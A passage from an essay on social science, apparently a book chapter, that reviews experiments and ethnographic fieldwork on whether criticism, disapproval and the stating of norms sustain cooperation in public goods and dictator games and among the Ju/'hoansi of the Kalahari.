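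Suppose that δ starts at 0.5 and falls by a tenth with each round in which a player is exposed to disapproval. It is then 0.45 in the second round, about 0.41 in the third and 0.36 in the fourth, when the player stops contributing. Masclet and colleagues found that disapproval points had become less effective than fines by the last of the ten rounds in which players could use them. This fits the account, though players could also have learned that the points led to nothing. But when disapproval works as a deterrent, it is seldom used, because a player who contributes everything receives none. Such a player has little chance to get used to it, so repetition should mainly dull the sensitivity of players who were already defecting.

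### What the view predicts

Hollander showed that approval can sustain cooperation if people value it enough. *Social Approval, Competition, and Cooperation* objects that he did not say when they will. Without an independent measure of δ, one could explain every success of criticism by a high δ and every failure by a low one, so the view could not be tested.

If people dislike disapproval itself, they should contribute more in a one-time anonymous game when others will see their individual contributions. If they also dislike being told of the disapproval, they should contribute even more when the others can send them a message. The effect may be weaker than in ordinary life, because shame depends on others identifying the offender, and a player known only as a figure on a screen is hard to identify.

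Criticism should deter defection as well in a known last round as in any earlier one, provided that players are still as sensitive to it and others can still criticise them afterwards. Total contributions may still fall, because selfish players no longer need to keep the conditional cooperators contributing. The right comparison is therefore between a last round after which players can criticise each other and one after which they cannot.

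Disapproval should also deter withholding more reliably when the audience is larger and the sums are smaller. With seven observers instead of three, each giving half a point per withheld unit, a player who still gained 0.6 by withholding would face 3.5 points, and the threshold for δ would drop from 0.4 to about 0.17. If each unit were worth ten times as much money but a point of disapproval hurt no more than before, δ measured in units would fall to a tenth of its value. A player whose δ was 0.5 would drop to 0.05 and stop contributing.

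## The view that criticism works by stating the norm

Anna may have paid nothing into the oil fund because she thought it was optional. If Ben tells her that everyone in the house puts in £50 a month, she may pay at once, without fearing for next winter's heating or caring much what Ben thinks of her. On this view, praise and criticism work chiefly by informing people what the group expects of its members, and that the other members expect it too.

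This information matters to conditional cooperators, who have to guess what others will do. A player who wants only to earn as much as possible in the current round has no use for it.

Suppose four conditional cooperators play the public goods game, each contributing the average he expects from the other three. If they all expect 5 units, they all contribute 5, and each round proves them right. Each earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 23. Now one of them says that everyone should put in 15. If they all expect the others to do so, they all contribute 15, are again proved right, and each earns 20 − 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 29. Nobody had to be threatened or shamed, because all four were willing from the start to contribute 15 if they expected the others to.

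The remark has to reach everyone, however. If Ben says it only to Anna, she may expect 15 units from him but still only 5 from each of the other two. That averages about 8.3, so she contributes about 8 units instead of 15.

### Reminders that inform nobody

In *Do the Right Thing*, Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014) showed moral messages to people in the middle of a public goods game. In their first experiment, 320 students at Berkeley played twenty rounds in pairs, and the computer re-paired them every round within groups of eight. Each player had 10 points, and each point he put into the joint account paid 0.7 to him and 0.7 to his partner. After ten rounds, every member of a group saw the same message. One message stated the golden rule, that one should treat others as one would like to be treated, and recommended contributing all 10 points. After players saw it, average contributions rose from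 1.11 points to 4.38 in the next round. They rose from 1.77 to 3.70 after a message that made the same recommendation without a moral reason, and from 1.64 to 2.18 after a blank message.

The instructions stated that the computer chose the message at random, so the message could not show players what their group expected. Players also knew the golden rule beforehand. The message seems to have reminded them of a standard they already held, which suggests that stating a norm can change what people do without teaching them anything.

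Expectations still mattered. The golden rule had a weaker effect in a later experiment, in which players knew that any other member of their group had at most a 50 per cent chance of having seen the same message. But in a further experiment, a moral message raised contributions even among players who knew that their partners had seen a blank one. A conditional cooperator who merely matched the contribution he expected would not have responded to that message. Dal Bó and Dal Bó conclude that moral messages change both what people expect of others and what they want to do themselves.

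### Players who talk about the norm

In those experiments the messages came from a computer. In *Norm Talk and Human Cooperation*, Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2019) let the players themselves talk. They distinguish injunctions, which state what people should do, from gossip, which expresses approval or disapproval of what an absent person did.

Their first experiment had 212 participants in the United States, recruited online, in 53 groups of four. In each of 31 rounds, a player either kept 100 points or contributed them all. Each contributed point gave every group member 0.3 or 0.4 points, depending on the group. Players did not know how many rounds there would be, and after each round they learned only how many of the four had contributed.

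In some groups, players could exchange messages chosen from menus after every five rounds. Each player saw one member's record over those rounds and could send a message to a different member. The sender could say, for example, that person B had contributed very little and that he strongly disapproved of this, or that everyone should contribute a lot, or both. The receiver could reply that he agreed or disagreed. The message never went to the person it was about, so the experiment did not test a direct rebuke.

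Contributions fell over time in the silent groups. In the talking groups they rose after each opportunity to talk and then fell again. Where the account paid 0.3 per point, the share of players contributing rose on average from 18 per cent just before talk to 28 per cent just after it. Where it paid 0.4, the share rose from 45 to 60 per cent. The odds that a player would contribute were 2.2 times as high in the first round after talk as in the fifth, 1.8 times in the second and 1.4 times in the third. The fourth round did not differ clearly from the fifth.

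Part of this rise may have come from the pause in play during communication rounds, which the silent groups did not have. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's players gave slightly more even after a blank message. The players here also did not always encourage contributing. Of the 490 messages that combined gossip with an injunction, 96 included one of the most selfish injunctions on the menu, such as that everyone should keep a lot for themselves.

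The second experiment separated the two kinds of talk. Its 208 participants played in 52 groups, which could send injunctions, gossip, both or nothing. Contributions were highest in the groups that could only gossip. Gossip clearly slowed the decline in contributions, while the evidence that injunctions did so was weaker. An injunction made a difference mainly when the receiver replied that he agreed with it. Receiving gossip that favoured contributing was associated with 2.6 times the odds of contributing in the next round, however the receiver replied. Agreement may be only a sign that a player already meant to contribute.

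Shank and colleagues suggest that gossip reminds people of both the norm and their own reputations. A simpler possibility is that the gossiping groups contributed more because players knew others could see their records. Players who could gossip saw one another's records, while players who could only send injunctions saw no individual records.

In a third experiment, 193 people rated what such messages meant on a scale from −2 to +2. Gossip scored 1.53 as a statement that people should contribute, almost the same as an explicit injunction (1.57). It scored 0.23 as a promise to contribute if the other person did, compared with 0.58 for the injunction. People evidently infer a norm from a remark that only expresses approval or disapproval of someone. This does not show that the norm is what influences their behavior, since gossip also scored 0.98 as a sign that the speaker disliked free riders.

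The fourth experiment compared injunctions and gossip with promises of the form "I will contribute if you agree to". Its 256 participants played 16 rounds in 64 groups. Injunctions did better than promises, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), and gossip did not clearly differ from promises. These results are less definite than the paper's summary, which describes norm talk as superior to such promises. Gossip also no longer did better than injunctions.

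### Why the effect fades

Shank and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because talk leads people to expect more from one another than the group then gives, and they give less as they find this out. This explanation fits conditional cooperators well.

Suppose three conditional cooperators and one free rider play the game with 20 units, and talk leads the three cooperators to contribute 15 each. Each cooperator sees the other three players contribute 15, 15 and 0, an average of 10, and contributes 10 in the next round. Each cooperator's contribution then falls to about 6.7, 4.4 and 3.0 over the next three rounds. One person who ignores the message is enough to undo most of its effect in five rounds.

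Contributions rose briefly after each opportunity, so players who were hopeful again at the next one were right to expect another rise.

The decline could also occur because people stop thinking about the norm. In a group where everyone contributes after talking, contributions should hold up if disappointment causes the decline, but fall if fading attention does. The published averages do not show which explanation is right.

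### Fines with and without a stated norm

If people give up because others do not comply, stating the norm should work better when something else restrains the free riders. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, tested the combination with 144 students in Valencia, who played thirty rounds in fixed groups of four. In rounds 11 to 20, a third of the groups could fine one another, at a cost of one unit for every three that the target lost. Another third could send messages, and the rest could do both. A message said how much one should contribute and gave one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was what one should do, or that there would otherwise be consequences for the receiver. The groups contributed these average amounts, out of 20:

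| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Messages only | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Fines and messages | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

In rounds 11 to 15, groups with messages alone contributed about as much as groups with both messages and fines, and they fell behind only later. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that stating the norm raises cooperation and that punishment maintains it. Messages also reduced the need for fines. Players assigned an average of 1.24 punishment points when they could not send messages and 0.16 when they could. Over rounds 11 to 20, groups with both earned 31 per cent more than groups with fines alone.

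This is good evidence that a fine works better when the target knows what it is for. Someone who loses six units without explanation has to work out whether he gave too little, and how much would have been enough. The evidence is less clear about norms themselves, because one of the three reasons was a threat. Players with both tools relied mainly on the first reason, that everyone would be better off, but a receiver could still read a demand for 15 units as a warning of a fine. The groups with fines alone had also contributed the least before fines were available, though that difference may be due to chance.

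The decline in the groups with messages alone is hard to explain with a simple version of the view. Their members had been telling one another for several rounds how much to contribute, so ignorance of the norm can hardly have caused it. They had also learned that many people did not follow the norm.

### A reminder or a rebuke

If criticism works by stating the norm, a polite reminder should work as well as a rebuke. Neither *Norm Talk and Human Cooperation* nor *Punish and Voice* can test this, because nobody in either study scolded a defector to his face. In a direct test, some defectors would hear only that the group expects 15 units, and others would also hear that they have been selfish. Dal Bó and Dal Bó mention a study of late library returns by Apesteguia, Funk and Iriberri, in which a bare email reminder worked as well as one that also explained why punctual returns matter. This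 slightly favours plain reminders, but neither email was a rebuke.

The view also implies that criticism should add nothing once everyone knows the norm. Taken strictly, this prediction fails in Shank and colleagues' experiments. All their players, including the silent ones, had read the menu of messages beforehand, and in the first experiment contributions still rose after the sixth opportunity to talk. A defender of the view could reply that people need reminding, or that they need fresh grounds to expect others to comply. This is plausible, and the golden rule experiments support it. But the view is hard to refute if it can explain the effect by ignorance of the norm or, when people know the norm, by forgetfulness. Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018), in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation*, warn that almost any behaviour can be explained as norm-driven unless researchers identify the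 norm independently.

Criticism should be most useful where the norm is unclear. If the housemates have never settled whether to split the oil equally or by the size of their rooms, Anna can learn from "you're £20 short" which rule they have in mind. *Punish and Voice* supports this indirectly, since saying how much to contribute made fines more effective, but it did not compare clear norms with unclear ones. Disapproval points would make a useful comparison, because they show that somebody objects but not what he wants. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, cooperation among language-model agents dropped sharply when they could send only a 1 or a 0 and shared no convention about which was good.

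Praise may even state the wrong norm. *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* is the title of a 2024 paper by Anderson and colleagues. If people understand praise that way, thanking Anna warmly for paying her share could suggest to her that she did not have to pay it.

### Norms that nobody minds breaking

One might reply that a rule is hardly a norm if nobody resents others breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes people as tending from an early age to enforce norms as well as identify and adopt them. Suppose a notice in the kitchen asks everyone to label their food, but nobody does and nobody minds. A housemate who politely reads it out to a newcomer tells him very little about what the others expect of him. By contrast, Ben's annoyance about the oil is evidence that people take that rule seriously.

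This seems right, so a rebuke can convey more than a reminder even if criticism works only as information. A polite reminder should work as well as a rebuke only when the target already knows that people mind. But further rebukes soon lose this advantage. Once Anna knows that all three housemates resent her not paying, she learns no more from another angry remark than from a calm one.

The reply also makes it harder to tell this view from the view that disapproval is itself a penalty. If learning the norm includes learning that people will think badly of her, Anna may pay because she dislikes that thought. The two views predict different behavior when nobody can find out who failed to contribute. The groups that could send only injunctions came close to this, since their members saw how many had contributed but never who. Contributions in these groups seem to have declined somewhat more slowly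 than in the silent groups. Fear of being identified cannot easily explain this difference, although guilt might. The statistical evidence for the difference was weak, and the difference may be partly due to the pauses.

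## Does disapproval change behaviour when nothing follows it?

A person who is fined loses money and also learns that somebody objects to what he did. In 2000 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which players of a public goods game contributed much more once they could fine one another. The loss of money, the objection, or both could have caused the increase. Masclet and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment and let players in some groups express disapproval without imposing a fine.

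### Disapproval points and fines

The players were students at Purdue University and at a university in Lyon. They played 30 rounds of the four-player game with 20 units each, in three blocks of ten. In the first and last blocks they could only contribute. In the middle block, each player saw what the other three had contributed and could give each of them up to ten points. In twelve groups, each point removed a tenth of what the target had earned in that round, and the sender paid to give it. In the other eleven groups, the points did not affect anyone's earnings, and the instructions defined ten points as the strongest disapproval.

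These 23 groups stayed together for all 30 rounds, but the screen listed contributions in random order and without names, so a critic could not target the same person from one round to the next. In three further sessions, players with costless points changed groups every round from round 11 and never met the same person twice in a row.

Average contributions in the groups with fines rose from 6.03 units in the first block to 11.14 in the second. In the fixed groups with costless points, they rose from 6.55 to 8.97. Both kinds of points worked about equally well in rounds 11 to 15, but by round 20 the fines were clearly working better. After players lost the power to give points, average contributions fell in all 23 groups.

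With costless points, seven of the eleven groups contributed more in the second block than in the first. But contributions usually fall as players repeat the game, so the points may also have helped groups whose contributions stayed level.

The players who kept changing groups averaged only 4.97 units in the second block, although they had started no lower than the others. We would expect this if the points worked partly as warnings. A player in a fixed group who receives twenty points can infer that at least two of the others are unhappy with him and may soon stop contributing, whereas a player about to change groups has less reason to care.

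However, no changing groups played rounds 11 to 20 without points, so it is unclear what 4.97 should be compared with. Contributions might have fallen further without them. Masclet and colleagues found that in the changing groups, too, low contributors tended to raise their contributions more when they had received more points. They take this as a sign that people respond to disapproval for non-strategic reasons.

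Players in the fixed groups did not know whether another block would follow round 20, and one did, so they still had some reason to stay on good terms with one another. Round 20 was therefore not a known last round, in which criticism should have no effect if words deter only through what follows them.

### One critic or several

When points were fines, players who received even one tended to contribute more in the next round, so a single punisher could be enough. When points cost nothing, players tended to contribute more only if they had received over 15 of a possible 30, and those who received fewer tended to contribute less. Each player could give another at most ten points, so passing 15 took disapproval from at least two people. Masclet and colleagues suggest that informal criticism may change someone's behaviour only when he recognises some consensus that he has contributed too little.

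If this is right, Ben will do little to change Anna's behaviour by scolding her on his own, and he should first find out whether Carla agrees with him. But there is a simpler explanation. Players gave more points to those who had contributed less, so anyone with more than 15 points had probably contributed very little, and a player who has contributed nothing cannot go any lower. Players below the average also tended to move back towards it, whatever points they received.

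Masclet and colleagues allowed for this second tendency and still found that low contributors increased their contributions more when they received more points. They call the finding a conjecture, since something else correlated with the points could have caused the change.

Even if the points did cause the changes in contributions, a single critic may have had some effect. A player who would have cut his contribution by three units if nobody had objected might cut it by two because one person did. He would still count among those who contributed less after criticism, although the criticism made his cut smaller. The average change turned from a fall into a rise at roughly fifteen points, but disapproval may have begun to affect contributions well below that.

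A consensus also requires people to disapprove of the same things. *What Behaviors are Disapproved?*, a 2012 experiment at Maastricht University, asked 90 recipients to judge how another person might divide money between the two of them in five games. In the best simple description of their answers, 41 recipients disapproved of choices that harmed them and 49 disapproved of choices that made the total smaller. Free riding in a public goods game does both, because every unit withheld costs each of the others 0.4 units and the group 0.6. Players should therefore find it easier to agree about free riders than about someone who takes a larger share of a fixed sum.

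### What the players earned

When nobody has to pay for punishment, players earn on average 20 units plus 0.6 times their average contribution. With costless points, this comes to about 25.4 units a round in the middle block, up from 23.9 in the first. In the groups with fines, the same formula gives 26.7 units in the middle block, before subtracting the cost of the fines players sent and received.

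In rounds 11 to 15, the fines cost players more than they gained from higher contributions, so they earned less than players with costless points, although the evidence for this difference is fairly weak. As contributions in the groups with fines rose, players punished one another less, and in rounds 16 to 20 players earned similar amounts under both systems.

Some low contributors also fined people who had contributed a lot, which Masclet and colleagues attribute to spite. Players who had contributed more than average tended to contribute less after being fined, perhaps in retaliation. Neither pattern appeared reliably with costless points. A spiteful player has less reason to assign points that don't reduce the other person's earnings.

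### Could a fresh start explain the rise?

Masclet and colleagues introduced the option to punish in the same block for every group, and that block began with new instructions. A fresh start may by itself raise contributions, because players who have given up on one another see a chance to try again.

But the first and last blocks were also fresh starts, and neither offered points. In all eleven fixed groups with costless points, players earned more on average in rounds 11 to 15 than across rounds 1 to 5 and 21 to 25. Average earnings in these groups depended only on contributions, so contributions must also have been higher. A fresh start therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, although groups that played all three blocks without points would have provided a better test.

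A later experiment at the University of Strasbourg did include groups without points. In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, Lefebvre and Stenger (2020) had 200 people play 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with the same payoffs as in the earlier game. Some groups could never give points. Others could give them in the first 15 rounds and knew from the beginning that they would then lose this ability. Because these groups could express disapproval from the first round, the game did not restart when disapproval became possible.

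Lefebvre and Stenger compared fines, money rewards, costless approval points and costless disapproval points. Disapproval again raised contributions above those of groups without points, but it was the weakest of the four incentives. Fines did better than disapproval even in the first five rounds, whereas Masclet and colleagues had found no early difference. After round 15, groups that had used disapproval points still contributed more on average than groups that had never had any points, which makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a brief reaction to novelty.

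Noussair and colleagues read players' faces and found that those with more positive expressions tended to contribute more, to give more disapproval to free riders and to raise their contributions in the next round. They take this to support the idea that costless disapproval works because cooperating feels good. Another explanation is that players contribute to escape something unpleasant. These correlations do not show which explanation is right, since a player may look pleased because his group is doing well, and contribute more for the same reason.

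### Criticism that comes too late to be a warning

In all of these fixed groups, another round followed the criticism, or might have. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2008), in *Anticipated verbal feedback induces altruistic behavior*, object that this makes it impossible to tell whether players want to avoid the unpleasantness of criticism or its effect on their later earnings, so they had strangers interact only once.

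Ellingsen and Johannesson recruited 276 new students at the Stockholm School of Economics to play a dictator game, in which one person, the divider, decides how to split a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. Each divider received an envelope containing six 20-kronor notes, worth about $16 in all, went behind a screen, took out as many notes as he liked and sealed the envelope. An assistant carried the envelopes to the recipients in another room. Each recipient kept whatever was inside and wrote the amount on a form.

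In 53 pairs the exchange ended there. In the other 85, the recipient could also write any message on the form, and the assistant took it back to the divider, who read it. The dividers knew about this before they chose. Neither the other students nor the experimenters could find out which divider had made which decision.

Dividers gave away an average of 24.8 per cent of the money when the recipient could not reply, and 34.1 per cent when the recipient could (p = 0.023). The share who gave nothing fell from 42 to 21 per cent, and the share who gave half rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

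A divider who cared only about money would have kept all six notes in both cases. The message could not reduce his earnings, and its writer did not know who he was and could not tell anyone else. The result counts strongly against the claim that people heed criticism only because of what may follow it. Even if people learned to dislike criticism because retaliation often follows it, the Stockholm students had no reason to fear any.

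The recipients had no material reason to write either, yet all 18 who received nothing did. Seventeen expressed disapproval, often in foul language. One falsely wrote "I know who you are", which might have made the divider feel less sure of being anonymous. Other experiments also suggest that people want to express their anger. In an ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offered split, which leaves both players with nothing. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, found that limits on expressing emotion in this game can make people use costly punishment more.

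### What the prospect of a reply adds

Recipients in Stockholm could think badly of a divider who left them nothing whether or not they could reply, so a dislike of being thought badly of cannot by itself explain the difference between the two groups. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest that reading an angry message causes more shame than just knowing that someone is angry. But expecting a message may also have reminded dividers of the recipient, or of the norm of sharing equally.

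People may respond to disapproval because they dislike criticism or because it reminds them to be generous, and an experiment on paying for feedback helps to separate these explanations. In *The Value of Verbal Feedback in Allocation Decisions*, Schmidt, Schwieren and Vollmann (2020) measured how much people who had already divided money would pay to receive or avoid a message from the person affected. Some who had behaved selfishly were willing to pay to avoid it, and people gave shame and fear of negative feedback as the main reasons for avoidance. A reminder could no longer change how they divided the money, so their willingness to pay is what one would expect if criticism itself is unpleasant.

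It is less clear whether a harsh tone adds anything. A divider already knows how much he gave, so he can learn only what the recipient thinks of it from the recipient's message. In *The Anticipatory Effect of Nonverbal Communication on Generosity*, Brook and Servátka (2015) ran a dictator game over NZ$10 with 188 students in New Zealand. Some recipients could not reply, some could write a message, and some could only draw a face inside an empty circle, which could convey little more than their opinion of the amount.

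Dividers gave NZ$2.67 on average when they expected no reply, NZ$3.44 when they expected a face and NZ$4.09 when they expected words. There was strong evidence that expecting words raised giving (p = 0.006), but only weak evidence that expecting a face did (p = 0.093). The gap between faces and words could be due to chance (p = 0.109). If expecting a face does raise giving, people respond to an expected evaluation even when it contains no description of what they did or should have done.

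Neither experiment had a group in which recipients could only write something neutral, such as "I received 20 kronor", so we cannot tell how much of the effect comes from the expected tone and how much from expecting to hear from the recipient at all. In *Avoiding the sharp tongue*, Xiao and Houser (2009) also found that fewer dividers in a one-time dictator game chose the split that earned them most when the recipient could write to them afterwards, but the comparison is suggestive at best. According to Ellingsen and Johannesson, who discuss an earlier version of the study, the effect was smaller than in Stockholm and the share of equal splits did not rise in the same way.

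Ellingsen and Johannesson point out that Xiao and Houser asked recipients not to use foul or threatening language and did not require dividers to read the messages. Dividers could therefore expect milder criticism and could avoid reading it. This fits the idea that harsher words deter more. But Xiao and Houser also offered only seven possible splits and did not let dividers keep more than 90 per cent of the money, so the language may not explain the different results.

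### How much difference it makes, and to whom

The two experiments with comparable figures produced these results:

| | Average share given, no reply possible | Average share given, written reply possible | Gave nothing, no reply possible | Gave nothing, written reply possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellingsen and Johannesson | 25% | 34% | 42% | 21% |
| Brook and Servátka | 27% | 41% | 30% | 16% |

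The prospect of a message thus shifted 9 to 14 per cent of the money from the divider to a stranger. This is a fairly large effect for a written message, but the sums were small. The difference in New Zealand was NZ$1.42, about six minutes' pay at the minimum wage of the time. These results do not show that people would give up a tenth of a month's salary to avoid a rude message.

Material threats seem stronger, though perhaps not by much. Xiao and Houser found that credible threats of monetary sanctions deterred selfish choices significantly better than messages did. But Ellingsen and Johannesson note that their dividers gave about 35 per cent, roughly as much as similar students had offered in an earlier ultimatum game, where recipients could reject offers. They did not assign students at random between the two games, so the comparison is rough.

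In Stockholm, nearly all of the increase came from fewer people giving nothing. Those who gave something gave about 43 per cent of the money on average, whether or not the recipient could reply. In New Zealand, the people who gave something also became more generous, and their average gift rose from NZ$3.81 to NZ$4.85. Fewer people gave nothing there too, but that fall could be due to chance. Expecting a message increased giving in both experiments, but the results differ on whether it mainly affects the most selfish people.

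The dividers could also expect thanks for a generous gift, and some may have given more for that reason. In the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, people who had shared equally were willing to pay to receive a message but not to avoid one. Some selfish people would pay to avoid the recipient's message, while others would pay to receive it. Those who wanted the message may have been curious or wanted to let the recipient vent his feelings, but they can hardly have dreaded what he would say.

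The number of critics and targets may matter as well. Noussair and colleagues report that a 2022 experiment by Mahmood and colleagues found that costless disapproval has a weaker effect in teams. Perhaps when several people are rebuked at once, each can think the rebuke is mainly about the others. If so, Ben would do better to complain to Anna than to "everyone who hasn't paid".

About a fifth of the Stockholm dividers kept all the money, although they knew that the recipient could write to them. Someone who keeps everything in a dictator game might still contribute in a public goods game, but suppose that one person in five free rides regardless of criticism. If groups of four form at random, about six in ten will contain at least one such person. The conditional cooperators in those groups will then reduce their own contributions, even if they are sensitive to disapproval. This may partly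 explain why disapproval points did as well as fines at first and then fell behind.

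## Does criticism need material sanctions behind it?

In the Stockholm experiment, a recipient could only write to a selfish divider. Critics outside the laboratory can usually do more. When Ben calls Anna selfish, he can also stop cooking for her, and she knows it. Even if words sometimes work on their own, most everyday criticism may work because of what the critic could do next.

The closest record of such criticism comes from the Ju/'hoansi, or !Kung, of the Kalahari. They had no police and no leaders who could give orders, though they took a few especially difficult cases to outside courts. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005), Wiessner analysed 308 conversations from her field notes. She recorded about half of them in 1974, when the Ju/'hoansi lived mainly by hunting and gathering, and the rest in 1996 and 1997, when they had settled in permanent villages. In blocks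 of three or four hours, she took notes on whatever groups of more than three people talked about, then followed what happened over the next days, weeks or months.

Her method favoured larger groups, and a single offence could prompt several of the conversations she counted. The percentages that follow therefore describe these villages at these times and are not precise rates.

### What people criticised and what they praised

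Someone criticised another person in 171 of the conversations, or 56 per cent. In 22 per cent of these cases the critics joked, mocked the offender or mimed his behaviour. In 41 per cent they complained or criticised outright, in 35 per cent they criticised harshly, and in 2 per cent they also used violence. The offender was present or within earshot in 69 per cent of cases, and in another 21 per cent close relatives were there who would certainly tell him.

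Praise occurred in only 22 conversations, or 7 per cent. People mostly praised things such as hunting, music and healing, and they praised generosity only once. Wiessner explains that the Ju/'hoansi expect those who have food to give to those who need it, without creating a debt. Even a "thank you" would imply that sharing is more than routine, and praise might raise one person above the others. The Ju/'hoansi may therefore avoid praise because they fear its influence, so its rarity doesn't show that it has none.

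Criticism was common, but little of it was about free riding in the narrow sense. Of the 235 issues raised, 43 were neglected obligations to kin and 32 were repeated stinginess, greed or laziness. Most of the others were troublemaking, drunkenness, sexual conduct, showing off, disputes over land and families who kept to themselves. Only five complaints were about low effort at work, although every camp had capable people who produced far less than others.

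Lazy people had lower standing, fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners, but others imposed these losses largely without scolding anyone. Men also kept quiet about how others shared meat, and women made all eight complaints. The men told Wiessner in private that they would give the offender nothing from their next kill. They seem to have held back because they feared that criticism between men would lead to a fight.

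A Ju/'hoan hunter could have more to lose by criticizing a man than by withholding help from him, although people naturally assume the opposite. If he leaves the man out when sharing meat, he keeps some of it for himself, but telling the man why risks a fight.

### What happened after the criticism

Wiessner recorded one outcome for each of the 171 cases and separated criticism by individuals from criticism by three or more people acting together:

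| Outcome | Individuals | Groups | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target heard but did not visibly respond | 27 | 39 | 66 (39%) |
| Critics rallied opinion against the target | 0 | 44 | 44 (26%) |
| Target put things right or considered it | 4 | 18 | 22 (13%) |
| Others told the critic to stop | 4 | 8 | 12 (7%) |
| Target defended himself or herself | 6 | 2 | 8 (4%) |
| Someone left for days, weeks or months | 1 | 6 | 7 (4%) |
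| Others refused to share or interact | 0 | 5 | 5 (3%) |
| Violence | 1 | 4 | 5 (3%) |
| Ostracism | 0 | 2 | 2 (1%) |

The 66 complaints that met with silence are hard to interpret. One respected leader, among the few who owned cattle, was criticised a good deal for showing off and failing to share meat. He said nothing, but later remarked that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared the meat widely. But when old people fell ill and blamed their relatives for neglecting them, the relatives often listened and carried on as before. Wiessner estimates that about a third of the 66 complaints did change behaviour. Adding those 22 cases to the 22 visible ones would make 44, or about a quarter of the total.

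Criticism succeeded in a quarter of the cases in Wiessner's notes, but we can infer little from that about how many offences it prevents. The people criticised were all people whom the prospect of criticism had already failed to deter. The notes could not include those who shared their meat because they did not want to hear about it at night from across the camp.

Wiessner thinks individuals had less power than groups to bring people into line, since 63 per cent of individual complaints met with no visible response, compared with 30 per cent of group criticism. This would fit Masclet and colleagues' suggestion that disapproval needs some consensus behind it. However, most of the gap comes from the 44 cases in which critics rallied opinion, which only a group could do and which was an action by the critics rather than the targets. The targets put things right or considered it in 14 per cent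 of group cases and 9 per cent of individual ones, and the second figure is based on four people.

The offences also differed. Individuals complained mainly about relatives who had neglected them, while groups dealt with conduct that disturbed the whole camp. Others hesitated to join an individual's complaint because, they said, they did not know the other person's heart. So the Ju/'hoansi cases do not settle whether Ben should bring Carla with him when he speaks to Anna.

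### From mockery to withheld meat

Wiessner observed two men whom others repeatedly put down for acting like big shots. Their critics began with jokes, but became harsh over the following days when the men did not change. People then would not share meat with one of the men, and he left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and shared it to appease his critics.

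The Ju/'hoansi understood mockery as a first step that could lead to material sanctions. According to Wiessner, anything stronger than a mild complaint had, or threatened to have, material consequences. People who complained harshly were unlikely to share with the target until their anger passed, and if it lasted, part of the camp might move away for weeks or months. Angry complaints usually came before anyone withdrew help, and arguments came before violence.

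When a Ju/'hoan woman shouts at her cousin, how loudly she shouts is a fair guide to whether she will share food with him the next day or refuse to. A harsh tone could therefore deter even people who do not mind harsh words. In the donation game, Luke had no way to punish Max himself, so Max could not infer from Luke's anger how he would fare.

This is good evidence that criticism deters through what follows it, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The man who slaughtered his cow may have been afraid of going without meat, or ashamed, or both. The obvious test is whether mild complaints, which threatened little, changed behaviour less often than harsh ones, but Wiessner's table of outcomes groups cases by the number of critics, not by the severity of their words. Even if it grouped them by severity, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because people presumably kept their harshest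 words for the worst offences and the most stubborn offenders.

Only 19 of the 171 cases in the table, or 11 per cent, involved material consequences (refusals to share, departures, violence or ostracism). The threat of them may still have deterred people. Conversations don't reveal when someone quietly gives a neighbour less, as Wiessner notes, and a threat need not be carried out often if the loss is large enough. If going without other people's meat for a month is ten times as bad for a man as sharing his own, then a chance of slightly more than one in ten of losing it should be enough to make him share.

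### What the critics risked

Among the Ju/'hoansi, a critic could lose a useful neighbour, break off a relationship he depended on, start a fight, waste time or become known as harsh. They called people who criticised often and harshly *tchi n!ai*, an angry or biting thing. Others told these critics to be quiet but were also relieved when somebody brought a tense matter into the open.

To measure the harm to critics, Wiessner took the 124 cases of group criticism that she could not explain as two people settling their own affairs. In 11 of them the critics suffered in some way, from strained relations and a pause in sharing to the loss of a camp member. All 11 concerned land, sex or leadership rather than sharing or free riding. In 18 of the 124 cases, the offender visibly reformed or said that he would. Violence was rare but hard to foresee. All five fights began between two people and spread,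 and of the eight targets who defended themselves, four ended up in a fight.

Criticism therefore carried little risk for the critic on most days, and Wiessner attributes this to how the Ju/'hoansi criticised. Any adult could do it, which spread the risk. Men often left it to women when a man's words might have led to blows. Nobody had to join in, and in 85 of the 128 cases of group criticism at least one person present stayed out of it. The recognised owner of the land, usually the most respected person in the camp, stayed out in 28 of the 45 conversations where he or she was present.

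We would call these people second-order free riders in a public goods game, but here their silence was useful because it left the offender with enough friends to stay in the camp and make amends. One of the best hunters in the area went into exile in nearby hills after others accused him of incest, but close relatives who had not turned against him kept visiting and even lived with him. By 1996 he was a respected member of the community again. A village that had expelled a family because of the wife's drinking and affairs welcomed the husband and children back after she died. Ali and Miller's model of ostracism implies that victims are more willing to report a betrayal when the community will eventually forgive it. The Ju/'hoansi may have forgiven for a simpler reason, since a camp of thirty people can't easily replace a good hunter.

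Wiessner also looked for people being punished for failing to criticise, but never saw it in all her years with the Ju/'hoansi. Young unmarried adults criticised least, so critics were not trying to impress potential mates. Relatives took one another's side somewhat more often than expected by chance, but distant relatives and non-kin also joined in regularly. She concludes that her data lend some support to strong reciprocity, the theory that people will make sacrifices to reward fair conduct and punish unfair conduct even when they get nothing back. She adds that everyone in the camp benefits from harmony in the group. Because of the second-order free-rider problem, though, that benefit does not explain why any particular person speaks up.

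### Is costly punishment rare outside the laboratory?

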